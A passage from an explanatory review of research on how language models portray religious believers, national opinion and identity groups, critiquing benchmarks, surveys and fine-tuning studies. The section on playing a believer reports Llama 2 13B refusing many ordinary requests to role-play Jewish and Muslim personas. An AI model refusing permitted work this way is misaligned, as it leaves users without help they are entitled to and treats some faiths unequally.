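Neither model scored lowest on religion. The study's main comparison gives "non-religious" scores of 0.952 and 0.946, identical to the scores for government and politics. The gap of about five points therefore seems to compare religion with the models' best subject.

The other two measures, which ignore the order of the options, hardly changed between religious and non-religious questions, and by those measures Gemini was slightly closer to the public on religion than on other subjects. The researchers also counted a question as religious only if it contained "religion" or "religious", so a question about prayer or karma that used neither word would have counted as non-religious. Without the score a uniform guess would get on each subject, it is also hard to say whether religious questions are harder for the models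 or just have less evenly divided answers.

We can learn little about India's religious minorities from national scores, because Hindus are about four fifths of the population. The study reports larger errors for minorities, but on a different kind of test, a benchmark of stereotypes called IndiBias. The model reads positive and negative scenarios about Indian religious communities and picks the more plausible one. The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players by their wins and losses, and subtracted each community's rating for positive scenarios from its rating for negative ones.

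GPT-4o-Mini judged negative scenarios more plausible for Shia Muslims (a difference of +28.9), Sunni Muslims (+23.3), Jains (+16.8) and Parsis (+16.5). For Hindus the difference was −13.0. Being a minority can't be the whole explanation, because Sikhs (−9.3) and Christians (−5.0) are also minorities in India. The preference may be slight, since a 29-point lead on the usual chess scale corresponds to winning about 54 percent of the time. A model that readily accepts negative scenarios about Shia Muslims is prejudiced against them, but this test can't show whether the model is wrong about what they believe.

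Another benchmark in the study, ThaiCLI, shows how a test of cultural sensitivity can reward a false claim about a group. One item is a request to describe mocking behaviour towards monks in Thailand. The preferred answer begins "No Thai person has ever mocked monks", and the penalised answer describes such behaviour. The preferred answer may be more respectful, but its claim about every Thai person is almost certainly false.

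The researchers tried two simple remedies. In one, they began the prompt with a phrase such as "You are a citizen of [country]", which brought answers to religious questions somewhat closer to the survey. In the other, they asked in a local language, using questions that human translators had prepared. The table shows the Jensen-Shannon distance from the survey on religious questions, where lower is better.

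| | English | Local language |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12B, in Sri Lanka (Sinhala) | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Mistral, 7B, in South Korea (Korean) | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B, in Taiwan (Chinese) | 0.88 | 0.81 |

By this measure, the local language helped in all three cases, and considerably in Sri Lanka. By the study's other measure that ignores order, the Hellinger distance, only the Sri Lankan result improved, from 0.49 to 0.47. The study states that local languages consistently help, but its discussion section says that the gaps sometimes grow in those languages. It also lists an alignment score of 0.95 for Llama 3.2 in Taiwan. With five options or fewer, a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.88 limits the alignment score to at most about 0.81, so the two figures can't describe the same ordinary survey questions.

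All five models are small or were already dated by late 2026, so the audit is weak evidence that current models do worse on religion than on other subjects. It does show that asking in English can understate how accurately a model can represent a country's religious opinions.

### Playing a believer

*Divine LLaMAs* (Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2024) studied the emotions that models assign to religious believers. Seven models answered as Jews, Catholics, Protestants, Muslims, Buddhists and Hindus, each in a devout, a practising and a merely cultural version, and as a non-religious person. In each persona, the models named the main emotion they would feel in 7,586 real situations that people had described in an earlier study, such as a grandmother's death or a betrayal by friends, which produced about three million answers in total.

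All seven models tended to attribute compassion to Buddhists, however observant the persona was. The Llama 2 models often answered "ahimsa" (non-violence) or "dharma" for Hindus, which are principles rather than emotions. Llama 3 models more often answered "krodha", a Sanskrit word for anger, so the stereotype nearly reversed between generations. The smaller Llama 3 model overwhelmingly answered "kvetch", a word of Yiddish origin for complaining, for Jews, and used it most for cultural Jews. The word wasn't among the larger model's 25 most common answers for Jews. Christians got a wider range of ordinary emotions.

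This is flattening, since people of one faith don't all react to a bereavement and a broken friendship with the same feeling. But the study compares the religions only with each other and doesn't check the results against what believers say they feel. Buddhism encourages compassion, and Buddhists may report it more often than other people do, so we can't tell from the results whether the difference is real or exaggerated.

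Some models also refused to play believers from certain religions. Llama 2 13B refused 56 percent of the prompts for Jewish personas and 32 percent for Muslim ones, compared with 6 percent for Catholics. The developers presumably wanted to prevent offensive answers. The newer models in the study rarely or never refused. Llama 3 70B refused fewer than one in a thousand prompts for any group, and GPT-4o refused none. GPT-4o also showed only small differences between religions, except for Buddhists.

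Models can also favour one religion when they play several believers at once. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which models simulated debates between a Christian, a Hindu, a Muslim and a Jew. The Christian won disproportionately often, whether the prompt was in Arabic, English or Russian.

ZeMKI's *Publication* (2026), a notice from a research centre at the University of Bremen, describes a newer archive of 960 answers to one religious question, which allows a closer look at differences within a religion. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered as twelve theological characters, six Christian and six Muslim. Each model answered ten times as each character through its programming interface, which sends the prompt directly, and ten times through the website that ordinary users see.

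The notice describes the material and gives no findings. Researchers could use the material to check whether the six Muslim characters differ from each other as much as six real theologians would, and whether the website changes the answers. But answers to a single question can't show whether models know a tradition's teaching in general, and these answers date from 2025.

### Answering from the right tradition

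Many religious questions have different correct answers in different churches. Baptists and Catholics, for example, disagree about whether infant baptism is valid. A model that gives only the Baptist answer misrepresents Catholic teaching, and one that says all Christians see baptism in much the same way misrepresents both.

Chao (2026), in *When AI Is Your Pastor*, uses this example to introduce FMG-BENCH, a set of 120 scenarios for testing how models handle Christian teaching and pastoral questions. The benchmark divides doctrine into three levels:

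- Primary doctrine (25 scenarios) covers the core claims of the historic creeds, such as the Trinity and the resurrection. A model should not present these as optional.
- Secondary doctrine (35 scenarios) covers matters on which churches seriously disagree, such as baptism, ordination and the moral teaching of particular traditions. A model should describe each tradition accurately.
- Tertiary doctrine (25 scenarios) covers less certain matters, such as the details of the end times. A model should not sound more certain than the churches are.

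The other 35 scenarios are pastoral and involve problems such as abuse, grief or addiction, where the right response may be to refer the person to a professional.

If a user asks from a Baptist, Catholic or Orthodox point of view, the model may not substitute another tradition's answer. A response can score at most 74 out of 100 if it misrepresents a named tradition on a question of secondary doctrine, and at most 49 if it denies a creed on a question of primary doctrine.

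Fourteen models answered without instructions and then under three versions of guidance. The first, general version told them to distinguish the levels of doctrine, cite only sources they could support and recommend human help when needed. The second also told them the user's tradition, and the third also asked them to point out where faithful Christians disagree.

| Average score out of 100 | No guidance | General guidance | Tradition added | Comparison added |
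|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary doctrine | 84.5 | 88.0 | 88.1 | 84.8 |
| Secondary doctrine | 88.7 | 91.4 | 91.8 | 90.9 |
| Tertiary doctrine | 90.1 | 91.7 | 91.1 | 91.0 |
| Pastoral questions | 85.7 | 92.3 | 91.5 | 88.6 |

Without guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 92.3, and Llama 4 Maverick scored lowest, at 73.5. The scores combine theological quality, use of sources, respect for the user's stated preferences, fairness to other views and, where relevant, whether the model recommended help, so they aren't percentages of correct statements. Guidance raised scores partly because the instructions told the models much of what the benchmark rewards.

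Only 16 of the 120 scenarios are about one named tradition. On those, the average score rose from 87.8 without guidance to 90.1 with general guidance and 91.2 when the prompt also named the tradition. Stating one's church in the question is an easy precaution, but it added only about a point in this test.

Asking for a comparison made invented sources one of the most common faults, with 54 cases in 2,198 answers (about 2.5 percent). The rate is low, but it matters for answers that attribute views to a group, because a model that has to say what each church believes may make up a source for it.

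The language models GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers. Human theologians had not yet reviewed the results. As a preliminary check, Chao had GPT-5.4 mark a sample of the answers in the roles of Southern Baptist, Roman Catholic, Eastern Orthodox, Presbyterian and Pentecostal reviewers. These simulated reviewers gave scores about nine points lower on average. They also found many cases the original judges had missed where answers glossed over disagreement between churches.

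The check is circular, because it uses a model to speak for Catholics and Baptists to test whether models can do so. The five simulated reviewers agreed closely on theological quality, with a reliability of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement). Chao reads this as strong agreement across traditions, but it could equally mean that the five personas barely differed, since post-trained models' personas tend to sound alike. The absolute scores are therefore uncertain, and Chao advises treating them as upper limits.

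The levels also aren't neutral between traditions, because they come from a Protestant scheme. Chao acknowledges that Catholics and Orthodox Christians don't regard the sacraments or ordination as secondary. To compensate, the benchmark penalises an answer that presents defined Catholic dogma as a private opinion. Contraception would presumably count as secondary too, because it falls under the moral teaching of a particular tradition, although the Vatican calls its position on it irreformable.

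Grading answers against the creeds also decides in advance whose beliefs count as Christian. Jehovah's Witnesses consider themselves Christians and reject the Trinity. An answer that lists their view as one Christian position describes them correctly but could lose marks for treating a core doctrine as optional.

*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that scores how well models' answers about health, money, relationships and other parts of life fit a Christian outlook. Twenty models scored about 17 points lower by Christian criteria than by pluralistic ones, and 31 points lower on faith and spirituality. These scores don't measure accuracy, because a model could lose points by giving secular advice without saying anything false about what Christians believe.

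### When an answer leaves religion out

People who ask how to save a marriage or cope with grief usually don't mention religion, and chatbots rarely mention it either. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) measured this with AllFaith, a benchmark of 150 questions on subjects such as forgiveness, addiction and the meaning of life, most of them from real conversations with ChatGPT. Twenty-seven models answered each question once, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked whether each answer referred to religious ideas, practices or leaders, even in passing. On average, about 8 percent did.

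For comparison, 1,125 Americans rated how strongly they would expect an answer to refer to religion, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). The average was around 3 ("maybe") in every category. More religious people gave higher ratings, but non-religious people still gave moderate ones. One question came from someone who felt they had made many mistakes over the past year and wanted to know what to do. By the study's count, 63 percent of people expected the answer to that question to mention religion, and one of the 27 models (4 percent) did so.

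The real gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The researchers started with 343 questions and kept the 150 on which people and models differed most. When collecting the questions, they had also told the sorting models to keep only those for which a good answer would probably involve religion. The ratings also don't show that people want a chatbot to bring religion up, because the researchers asked participants about a conversation between two ordinary people.

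The judge may also have been stricter than the rules. Wingate and colleagues print GPT-5.4's answer to the question about past mistakes as an example with no religious content, but the answer suggests talking to a "spiritual advisor". It is also unclear which topics models omit religion from most often, because according to the abstract they mention it more readily on abstract questions than on practical ones such as grief, while in the results section they mention it more often on grief and less often on meaning and ethics.

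One can object that leaving religion out doesn't misrepresent anyone. An answer that tells people to write down their mistakes and apologise makes no claim about what Catholics or Muslims believe, so it can't misstate their beliefs. Many users would also find unrequested religious advice intrusive, and the developers may have good reason to avoid it.

Wingate and colleagues argue that secular advice isn't automatically neutral. Most people in the world identify with a religion, and many rely on it in these situations, so in their view an assistant that consistently suggests therapists and never clergy gives a distorted picture of how people cope. They draw on older research on television and other media, where a group's absence can count as misrepresentation. They don't interpret their results as hostility to religion, and they accept that too much religion could feel like proselytising.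 They suggest that a model could mention religion as one possible resource, or ask whether the user would like a religious perspective, without bringing it into every answer.

The reply is reasonable as an argument about good advice, but it doesn't show that an answer misattributes views by leaving religion out. AllFaith gives full credit for mentioning prayer even if everything the answer says about prayer is wrong. Leaving religion out can make an answer inaccurate when the answer is presented as covering the range of views. If a user asks what people think about divorce and the model lists only secular positions, the list misrepresents what people think.

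*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, by the same research group (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026), examines how models advise people who are considering changing religion. Twenty models replied to a user who had always belonged to one of 14 religious or non-religious groups and now felt drawn to another. The study covered all 182 combinations, and GPT-5.4 rated how encouraging each reply was. On average, the models favoured joining over leaving most strongly for Catholics, Bahá'ís and Sikhs, and favoured leaving over joining for Jehovah's Witnesses, atheists and agnostics. The ratings measure the models' preferences, not how accurately they describe a group's beliefs. A model could describe Jehovah's Witnesses perfectly and still advise against joining them. The researchers don't call the differences bias, because religions differ in how open they are to converts and how much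 they demand of members.

### Which religions have been studied, and by whom

Research on language models pays little attention to religion. In *Religious Bias in LLMs is Significantly Understudied*, Carty, Fulda and Reade (2026) reviewed more than 12,000 papers on bias in language models and found far less work on religious bias than on other kinds. Carty and Fulda also worked on AllFaith and on the study of changing religion, so they have a stake in the subject, but *When Personalization Becomes Bias* also calls the literature scant.

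Much of the recent work comes from religious institutions. Four universities contributed to AllFaith: Brigham Young (Latter-day Saint), Baylor (Baptist), Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva (Jewish). The B. H. Roberts Foundation and the Simmons Research Endowment funded it. Chao works for Fide AI, an institute for evaluating AI in matters of faith. Skytland and several colleagues work for Gloo, a technology company that serves churches, and their work also had contributors from Biblica, a Bible publisher.

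These institutions have expertise that most AI laboratories lack, and they publish much of their method. But they decide what counts as a fault, and a secular group might not have counted leaving out religion as one. Their backgrounds also affect the questions. Of the 150 AllFaith questions, 26 came from Latter-day Saint sources, 7 from Protestant, 5 from Jewish and 3 from Catholic ones, and none from Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist organisations. This probably has a limited effect on the scores, because the other 109 questions came from ordinary users and a mention of any religion counts.

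Christian teaching is by far the best covered in this research, but FMG-BENCH tests it only in English. Chao mentions IslamicLegalBench, which tests models on the different schools of Islamic law and on whether they accept false premises. Hindus and Buddhists appear in these studies as personas or in national surveys, but none checks what models say about Hindu or Buddhist teaching. Sikhs, Jains, Parsis and Bahá'ís appear only in the tests of stereotypes and of advice on conversion. Israelsen and colleagues left out folk and tribal religions but recommend studying them.

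Some of these gaps will be hard to fill by copying the Christian tests, and Chao warns against applying the three levels of doctrine to other faiths. Hinduism has no catechism and no single authority that could issue one, so anyone testing a model's account of Hindu teaching first has to decide which texts, teachers or communities to check it against.

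## How well do models represent the opinions of countries and cultures?

When someone asks a chatbot whether divorce can be justified and mentions no country, the reply is the model's default answer. It may be closer to Swedish opinion than to Jordanian opinion, but it isn't a claim about either group. If the user asks how a person from Jordan would answer, the reply is an attribution, which can be checked against a survey of Jordanians. Discussions of cultural bias in language models often fail to distinguish the two, but a model whose default answers resemble Swedish opinion might still describe Jordanian opinion accurately.

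### Whose opinions the default answers resemble

Durmus and colleagues (2023) found that a model's default answers were closest to public opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) tested five GPT models and found that their values were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

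The pattern doesn't depend much on where a model comes from. Bulté and Terryn (2025), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, put 63 survey questions to ten models from American, European and Chinese companies. All ten models leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Their answers were fairly neutral on most topics and progressive on social tolerance.

Newer models still match the opinions of some Europeans better than others. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared the default answers of ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, Swedes scored highest on average and Bulgarians lowest, about 0.09 apart. Across the sample, the models were closer to people with more education and higher incomes, and closer to Protestants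 than to Muslims or Orthodox Christians.

A model can also score high by choosing answers near the middle of the scale, which are never very far from anyone's answer. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large had the highest overall scores, and both tend to do this. Some default answers aren't opinions. When Bulté and Terryn asked GPT-4 how important leisure is in its life, it sometimes replied "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", explaining that an AI needs no leisure.

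### What naming a country changes

Durmus and colleagues also named countries in their prompts. This could move the answers closer to opinion in the named country, but the model sometimes justified them with stereotypes. Bulté and Terryn found some crude stereotypes. Answering as a Dutch person, Gemini gave its ideal job as leading bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories, and Llama began several of its answers as a Russian with "Comrade".

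Tao and colleagues tested whether naming a country would correct the models' Western default. They told each model that it was an average human being who was born and lives in a particular country. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, this brought later GPT models' answers closer to the survey results for 71 to 81 percent of countries. For the rest, it had no effect or made the match worse.

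A more recent test suggests that the wording of the prompt matters a lot. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) gave four models 101 questions based on the World Values Survey, for 13 countries and in the local language. They used four versions of each prompt. For Egypt, for example, one was only a translation, one added "I am from Egypt", one told the model to answer as if it were from Egypt, and one asked how someone from Egypt would answer. The table shows how much closer each version brought the model's answers to the country's response distribution, compared with its default answers in English.

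| Reduction in distance | Translation only | User's country | Answer as a national | Predict a national's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

The default answers were 0.31 to 0.37 away from the surveys, so even the best prompt removed only about a fifth of the distance. Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models. Similarly, other researchers found that models were more accurate about American groups when they estimated a group's opinion than when they role-played the group.

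The remaining distance exaggerates the gaps in the models' knowledge, because each reply was a single answer, which can't match the spread of opinion in a divided country. If a country is evenly split on a yes-or-no question, "yes" and "no" are each 0.5 away from the real distribution.

Prompts that named a country helped most for places such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China. Asking for a prediction reduced GPT-5.4's distance by only 0.010 for Great Britain and 0.025 for the United States, and moved Qwen further from both. The models' default answers start much further from Jordanian opinion, which leaves more room for improvement, so the larger gain doesn't mean they describe Jordan better than Britain.

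The gains were also concentrated in a few subjects. GPT-5.4 came 0.187 closer on religion and science, and it got the order of countries by religiosity broadly right. It did badly on trust in institutions, where it overestimated trust among Indians and underestimated it among Chinese respondents. It also predicted that Argentines and Colombians would be slightly more optimistic about science than the world average, but they are less optimistic. Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that the models handle large, well-known contrasts between countries better than questions that require detailed knowledge of institutions.

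Models tend to exaggerate the differences between American parties, but they understate the differences between countries on some moral questions. Bulté and Terryn measured how much average answers varied across 11 countries, using the standard deviation divided by the mean. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, the figure was 0.59 for people and 0.29 for models that answered in English as a national of each country. On abortion, it was 0.45 for people and 0.18 for the models. Across all the World Values Survey questions, the figures were closer, at 0.21 for people and 0.18 for the models, so the models don't understate national differences in general. Perhaps developers train models to be tolerant on these moral subjects, and some of that training carries over when they answer as other people.

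The evidence so far suggests that models built in a country, or for its language, don't know that country better than other models do. Wedgwood and colleagues asked small models made for Arabic, Russian and Hindi to predict a national's answer, and none of them beat GPT-5.4 or Gemini in its own language. The Arabic model, Jais, even moved away from Arab opinion. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, a small Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, was closer to Slovaks and Americans than to Chinese respondents on the importance of God. But these models had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, so their small size may explain these results.

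### The language of the question

A user in Cairo who writes in Arabic hasn't told the model where they live. If the answer changes with the language, it could be because Arabic text contains different opinions, or because the model takes the language as a sign of the user's nationality. Either way, one can ask whether the change brings the answer closer to Egyptian opinion.

Bulté and Terryn tested the effects of language and nationality separately by asking ten models the same questions in 11 languages without naming a country, in those languages with a nationality named, and in English with a nationality named. Changing only the language altered the answers about as much as naming a nationality did, but improved their accuracy much less. The table shows how well the models' scores for the countries correlated with the countries' real scores, averaged over the ten models, on four of the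 six cultural dimensions in a survey by the psychologist Geert Hofstede.

| | Local language only | Local language and nationality | English and nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Indulgence | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Achievement and success | −0.07 | 0.06 | 0.37 |

The models did best in English on these four dimensions. With only 11 countries, the correlations are imprecise, but they all show the same pattern. From their full set of questions, Bulté and Terryn draw the more cautious conclusion that prompting in the local language as well as naming a nationality brings no further benefit. Durmus and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from translation, and in Wedgwood and colleagues' test, translation moved three of the four models' answers slightly away from those of people who speak the language.

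Other researchers have had better results with local languages. Liu, Kaneko and Chu found in an earlier study of 64 countries, summarised in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, that matching the language to the country helped modestly. In *Mind the Gap*, a small model described Sri Lankan opinion on religion better in Sinhala. Using the local language can therefore help with some models and countries, but it is a poor substitute for naming the country, because a prompt in Spanish doesn't by itself specify whether the model should describe Mexicans or Argentines.

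Translation can also change the question. In the World Values Survey, the English item on "having casual sex" becomes one about sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships in German, and one about sex outside marriage in Arabic. Real respondents answered these different versions too, so some apparent differences between cultures may come from the wording of the questions.

### Building a country from its people's values

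When a prompt gives only a country's name, the model has to infer what the people there are like. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) supplied that information using the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map. The map uses people's answers to ten survey questions to place their country on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression.

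To simulate Moldova, the researchers draw real Moldovan respondents from the World Values Survey and look up each person's answers to the ten questions. A language model has already written a short description, starting with "You", of someone who would give each possible answer. The ten descriptions that match a respondent's answers form their persona. The model being tested then answers a different survey question as each persona, and the researchers average the probabilities it gives to each option across personas.

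The descriptions have to be narrow. Someone who opposes homosexuality isn't necessarily conservative about everything else, so the researchers told the writing model to guard against such inferences. Descriptions written without this instruction produced less accurate answers.

The simulated Moldovans still agreed with each other too much. A higher temperature would spread the answers out but also pull the average towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues therefore add a correction. If pₖ is the model's probability for option k and rₖ is that option's number on the scale, the new probability is

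qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) × exp(β rₖ)

where T is the temperature and β is whatever value keeps the average answer unchanged. Suppose a model gives four options 5, 85, 9 and 1 percent, for an average of 2.06. A temperature of 3 on its own would raise the average to 2.26. With the correction, the percentages become about 25, 50, 18 and 7, and the average stays at 2.06. The researchers chose the temperature for each question using only the other questions.

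Researchers tested 12 models on 35 questions for the United Kingdom and nine places at the edges of the cultural map. The error is the difference between the predicted and real average answers, as a share of the scale's length.

| Average error | All ten | United Kingdom | Iceland | Ghana | Jordan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer as a typical human | 0.164 | 0.124 | 0.125 | 0.210 | 0.213 |
| Name the country | 0.154 | 0.117 | 0.157 | 0.174 | 0.170 |
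| Demographic personas | 0.138 | 0.100 | 0.114 | 0.175 | 0.167 |
| Value personas | 0.108 | 0.086 | 0.097 | 0.121 | 0.125 |

Value personas reduced the error by 30 percent compared with naming the country. Naming the country hardly helped on average and made the answers for Iceland clearly worse. The correction for spread doesn't change the averages, so it doesn't affect these figures, but it brought the variety of the answers much closer to that of real people's answers.

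The comparison isn't quite even, because the value personas contain survey answers from the same people the model has to predict. Some of the test questions also closely resemble the ten used to build the personas. For example, the map uses a question on the importance of God, and the test includes one on the importance of religion. Abels and colleagues compared their method only with other ways of prompting a model, so a simple statistical calculation from the same ten answers might do as well. The method could be useful for extending an existing survey to new questions, but it can't help with a country where nobody has done the survey.

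### Training a model on the groups it gets most wrong

Developers can also try to correct the model itself. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* reports a September 2026 attempt that used 63 groups from China, Slovakia and the United States, such as American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. For each group, the models rated the importance of God from 1 to 10 a hundred times. The real average ratings were 2.8 in China, 6.4 in Slovakia and 6.7 in the United States.

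The researchers fine-tuned two small models, each on the five groups it had described worst. These groups were all American for the Polish model Bielik and all Chinese for the Chinese model Qwen3-4B. Each model was trained on 1,000 to 1,200 examples, each giving a group's most common answer to another survey question. The researchers left out every question about religion, so that any improvement would have to come from something more general than memorised answers.

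| Average change in distance from the survey | Bielik | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| The five groups in the training data | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| Remaining American groups | +6.3% | −13.5% |
| Remaining Chinese groups | +50.2% | +27.6% |
| Slovak groups | −10.4% | +1.6% |

Bielik improved on all five of its target groups but got worse at describing Chinese people. The five groups it described worst were all American before the training and all older Chinese people afterwards. Qwen got worse at describing the people it was trained on.

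The study presents Bielik's improvement as a sign that the model learned transferable cultural patterns. A simpler explanation is that it learned to give higher numbers for every group, which fits the global upward shift the study describes. Higher numbers make the answers more accurate for religious Americans and Slovaks but less accurate for secular Chinese people. Training on the most common answer also doesn't teach a model to reproduce disagreement within a group.

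This result comes from one question and two small models, so it doesn't prove that fine-tuning always shifts error to other groups. Bielik's losses weren't statistically significant when averaged over all the groups outside the training data. Training on many countries at once seems safer than training on a few groups at a time, since it helped Cao and colleagues' models even with countries left out of the training. Either way, somebody has to check the groups that weren't in the training data.

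### Is a nation a culture?

Nearly all of this research treats a country as a culture, which Bulté and Terryn admit is "a gross simplification". Social scientists disagree about how well countries stand in for cultures. As Wightman and colleagues summarise the debate, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) argue that values vary much more within countries than between them, while Akaliyski and colleagues (2021) reply that nations are powerful cultural units, with a stronger effect than demographic differences within a country or religions that cross borders.

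Wightman and colleagues used their European data to test what predicts how close a person's answers are to a model's defaults. For most models, country alone explained between 15 and 22 percent of the variation between people, at least as much as 15 background traits combined, including age, education, income and religion. The gaps between countries barely shrank when the researchers reweighted each country to have the same mix of people, so they were not just due to some countries having more graduates or churchgoers.

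This gives limited support for treating countries as meaningful groups. Country and all 15 traits together explained at most 43 percent of the variation for any model, so most of the differences between individuals remained unexplained. For most models, country explained much less on 21 questions about basic personal values, such as how much a person cares about tradition or adventure, than on the full set, which included opinions on politics and institutions. Readers may therefore learn more about individual Bulgarians from a sentence about what Bulgarians think of their parliament than from one about what they value in life.

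The evidence is indirect, because the study predicts how close people's opinions are to a model's, not the opinions themselves. Two people who differ from the model equally but in opposite directions get the same score, although they disagree with each other more than either does with the model. The study also covers only Europe and Israel. In India or Nigeria, where several large religious and language groups share a country, a national average could easily hide more disagreement.

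## Do models speak like a group's members or like outsiders describing them?

When researchers asked GPT-4 to talk about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". It seems unlikely that many people with impaired vision would start there. A survey score would not reveal this problem, because the reply could still support the policy that most people with impaired vision prefer. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) give this reply as an example of misportrayal, which means speaking for a group as outsiders imagine it rather than as its members speak. They argue that misportrayal and flattening both result from how developers train models, so newer models trained in the same way will have the same faults.

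### Do these faults follow from training?

The argument about misportrayal starts from the fact that online text rarely mentions which groups its author belongs to. A blind person's post about immigration usually doesn't mention blindness. When a text does mention blindness, its author may be blind, but may also be a doctor, relative or journalist. A prompt containing the words "a person with impaired vision" therefore points the model towards text about blind people at least as much as text by them.

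This is plausible, but Wang and colleagues didn't count how often members and outsiders use a group's name, and the balance must vary between groups. Catholics and Democrats often introduce themselves as such in online arguments, so a model prompted with those labels may draw on members' own words more often. A model can also pick up other clues to an author's identity, such as dialect or the forum where a post appeared. The wording of the prompt probably matters too. "Speak from the perspective of a person with impaired vision" is an outsider's phrase, whereas Grief-Albert and colleagues' base models continued an interview in which the participant had already said "I am a Democrat".

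The argument about flattening is weaker. Wang and colleagues say that training rewards the likelier output and so discourages a range of answers. They name cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in pre-training. If a share pᵢ of writers give answer i and the model gives it probability qᵢ, the average error is

−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

Suppose 70 percent of writers favour a policy and 30 percent oppose it. A model that predicts 70 and 30 has an average error, measured by cross-entropy, of 0.61, while one that predicts 99 and 1 has an error of 1.39. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model reproduces the true split, so understating the disagreement among writers raises the error.

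Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, offer a proof that seems to show the opposite. They suppose that a model earns a reward whenever its answer matches the opinion of a user it knows nothing about. Its expected reward is then

U = Σ pᵢ × qᵢ

which is highest when the model always gives the most common answer. Tests that score a model on individual people's answers reward flattening for the same reason. The proof is correct, but Li and colleagues apply it to models that learn to predict the next token, and that training uses cross-entropy.

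Their rule better describes some post-training, in which a model earns rewards for whole replies that people or other models prefer. If most raters like the same kind of reply, the model does best by always giving it. Wang and colleagues make no claim about training that does something other than predict online text, but in Grief-Albert and colleagues' tests, post-trained models gave much more uniform replies than their base versions. Post-training is therefore probably a major cause of flattening.

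It is less clear whether post-training reduces misportrayal. All four of Wang and colleagues' models had some training as assistants and still misportrayed groups, but without a base model for comparison, the results don't show whether that training made the problem better or worse. It could easily make it worse, since the people who write and rate example replies are outsiders to most of the groups a model might speak for.

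Wang and colleagues also leave open what happens when developers train a model on text by authors whose identities they know. Williams and colleagues' model, fine-tuned on members' Reddit posts, comes close to this. The model often overcorrected the flattening, but their survey questions couldn't show whether it sounded more like a member.

### Comparing models with members and with outsiders

To test for misportrayal, researchers need answers from members and from outsiders who imitate them. Wang and colleagues collected both for 16 identities in the United States, defined by race, gender, race and gender together, age, or disability. For each identity, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 outsiders answered as they thought a member would, for a total of 3,200 participants. They tested 2023 versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-2-Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B. Each model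 wrote 100 replies to each question for each identity.

The study used nine kinds of open question. One was about what it is like to be a member of the group in American society, and two were about political opinions on subjects such as immigration and gun regulation. Three were labelling tasks, such as explaining whether a message is offensive. The other three tested only how varied a model's ideas are, without comparing them with human answers.

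The researchers removed words such as "woman" from the answers and turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For every model reply, they found the closest answer by a member and the closest by an outsider. They counted the test as misportrayal if the outsiders' answers were significantly closer on average. Five other measures compared the wording, the average embeddings, or a rating of each answer on a five-point scale. The table shows how many tests, across all measures and models, placed the models significantly closer to outsiders.

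| | What it is like to be a member (24 tests) | Political opinions (48 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |
| Member of Generation Z | not given | 27 |
| Woman | not given | 26 |

The labelling tasks showed no such effect, probably because everyone's answers were similar. The results for the remaining identities were weaker or depended on the measure.

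Wang and colleagues suggest that a model misportrays the groups that outsiders mention more often than members do. White Americans rarely bring up their own race, though other people may. Other people also often discuss non-binary people and people with impaired vision. The explanation fits the results, but Wang and colleagues didn't test it, and they didn't study parties, religions or nations.

The effect may also be smaller than the table suggests, for two reasons. First, members' and outsiders' answers didn't differ significantly in many cases, so a model could be closer to the outsiders without being far from the members. Second, the difference was clearer for Black people and Black women, who are not among the groups with the most misportrayal.

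The other reason is that some participants probably used a chatbot. One of the researchers read eight sets of answers and judged that a model had written 8 of the 100 by outsiders imitating women, but none of those by women. For non-binary people, the figures were 6 for outsiders and 2 for members. These answers stayed in the data. Because the main measure uses only the single closest human answer, a few chatbot answers from outsiders could make the models look like outsiders. For men and millennials, more of the suspected chatbot answers came from members, and the researcher didn't check the sets for White people or people with impaired vision, so chatbot use can't explain all the results.

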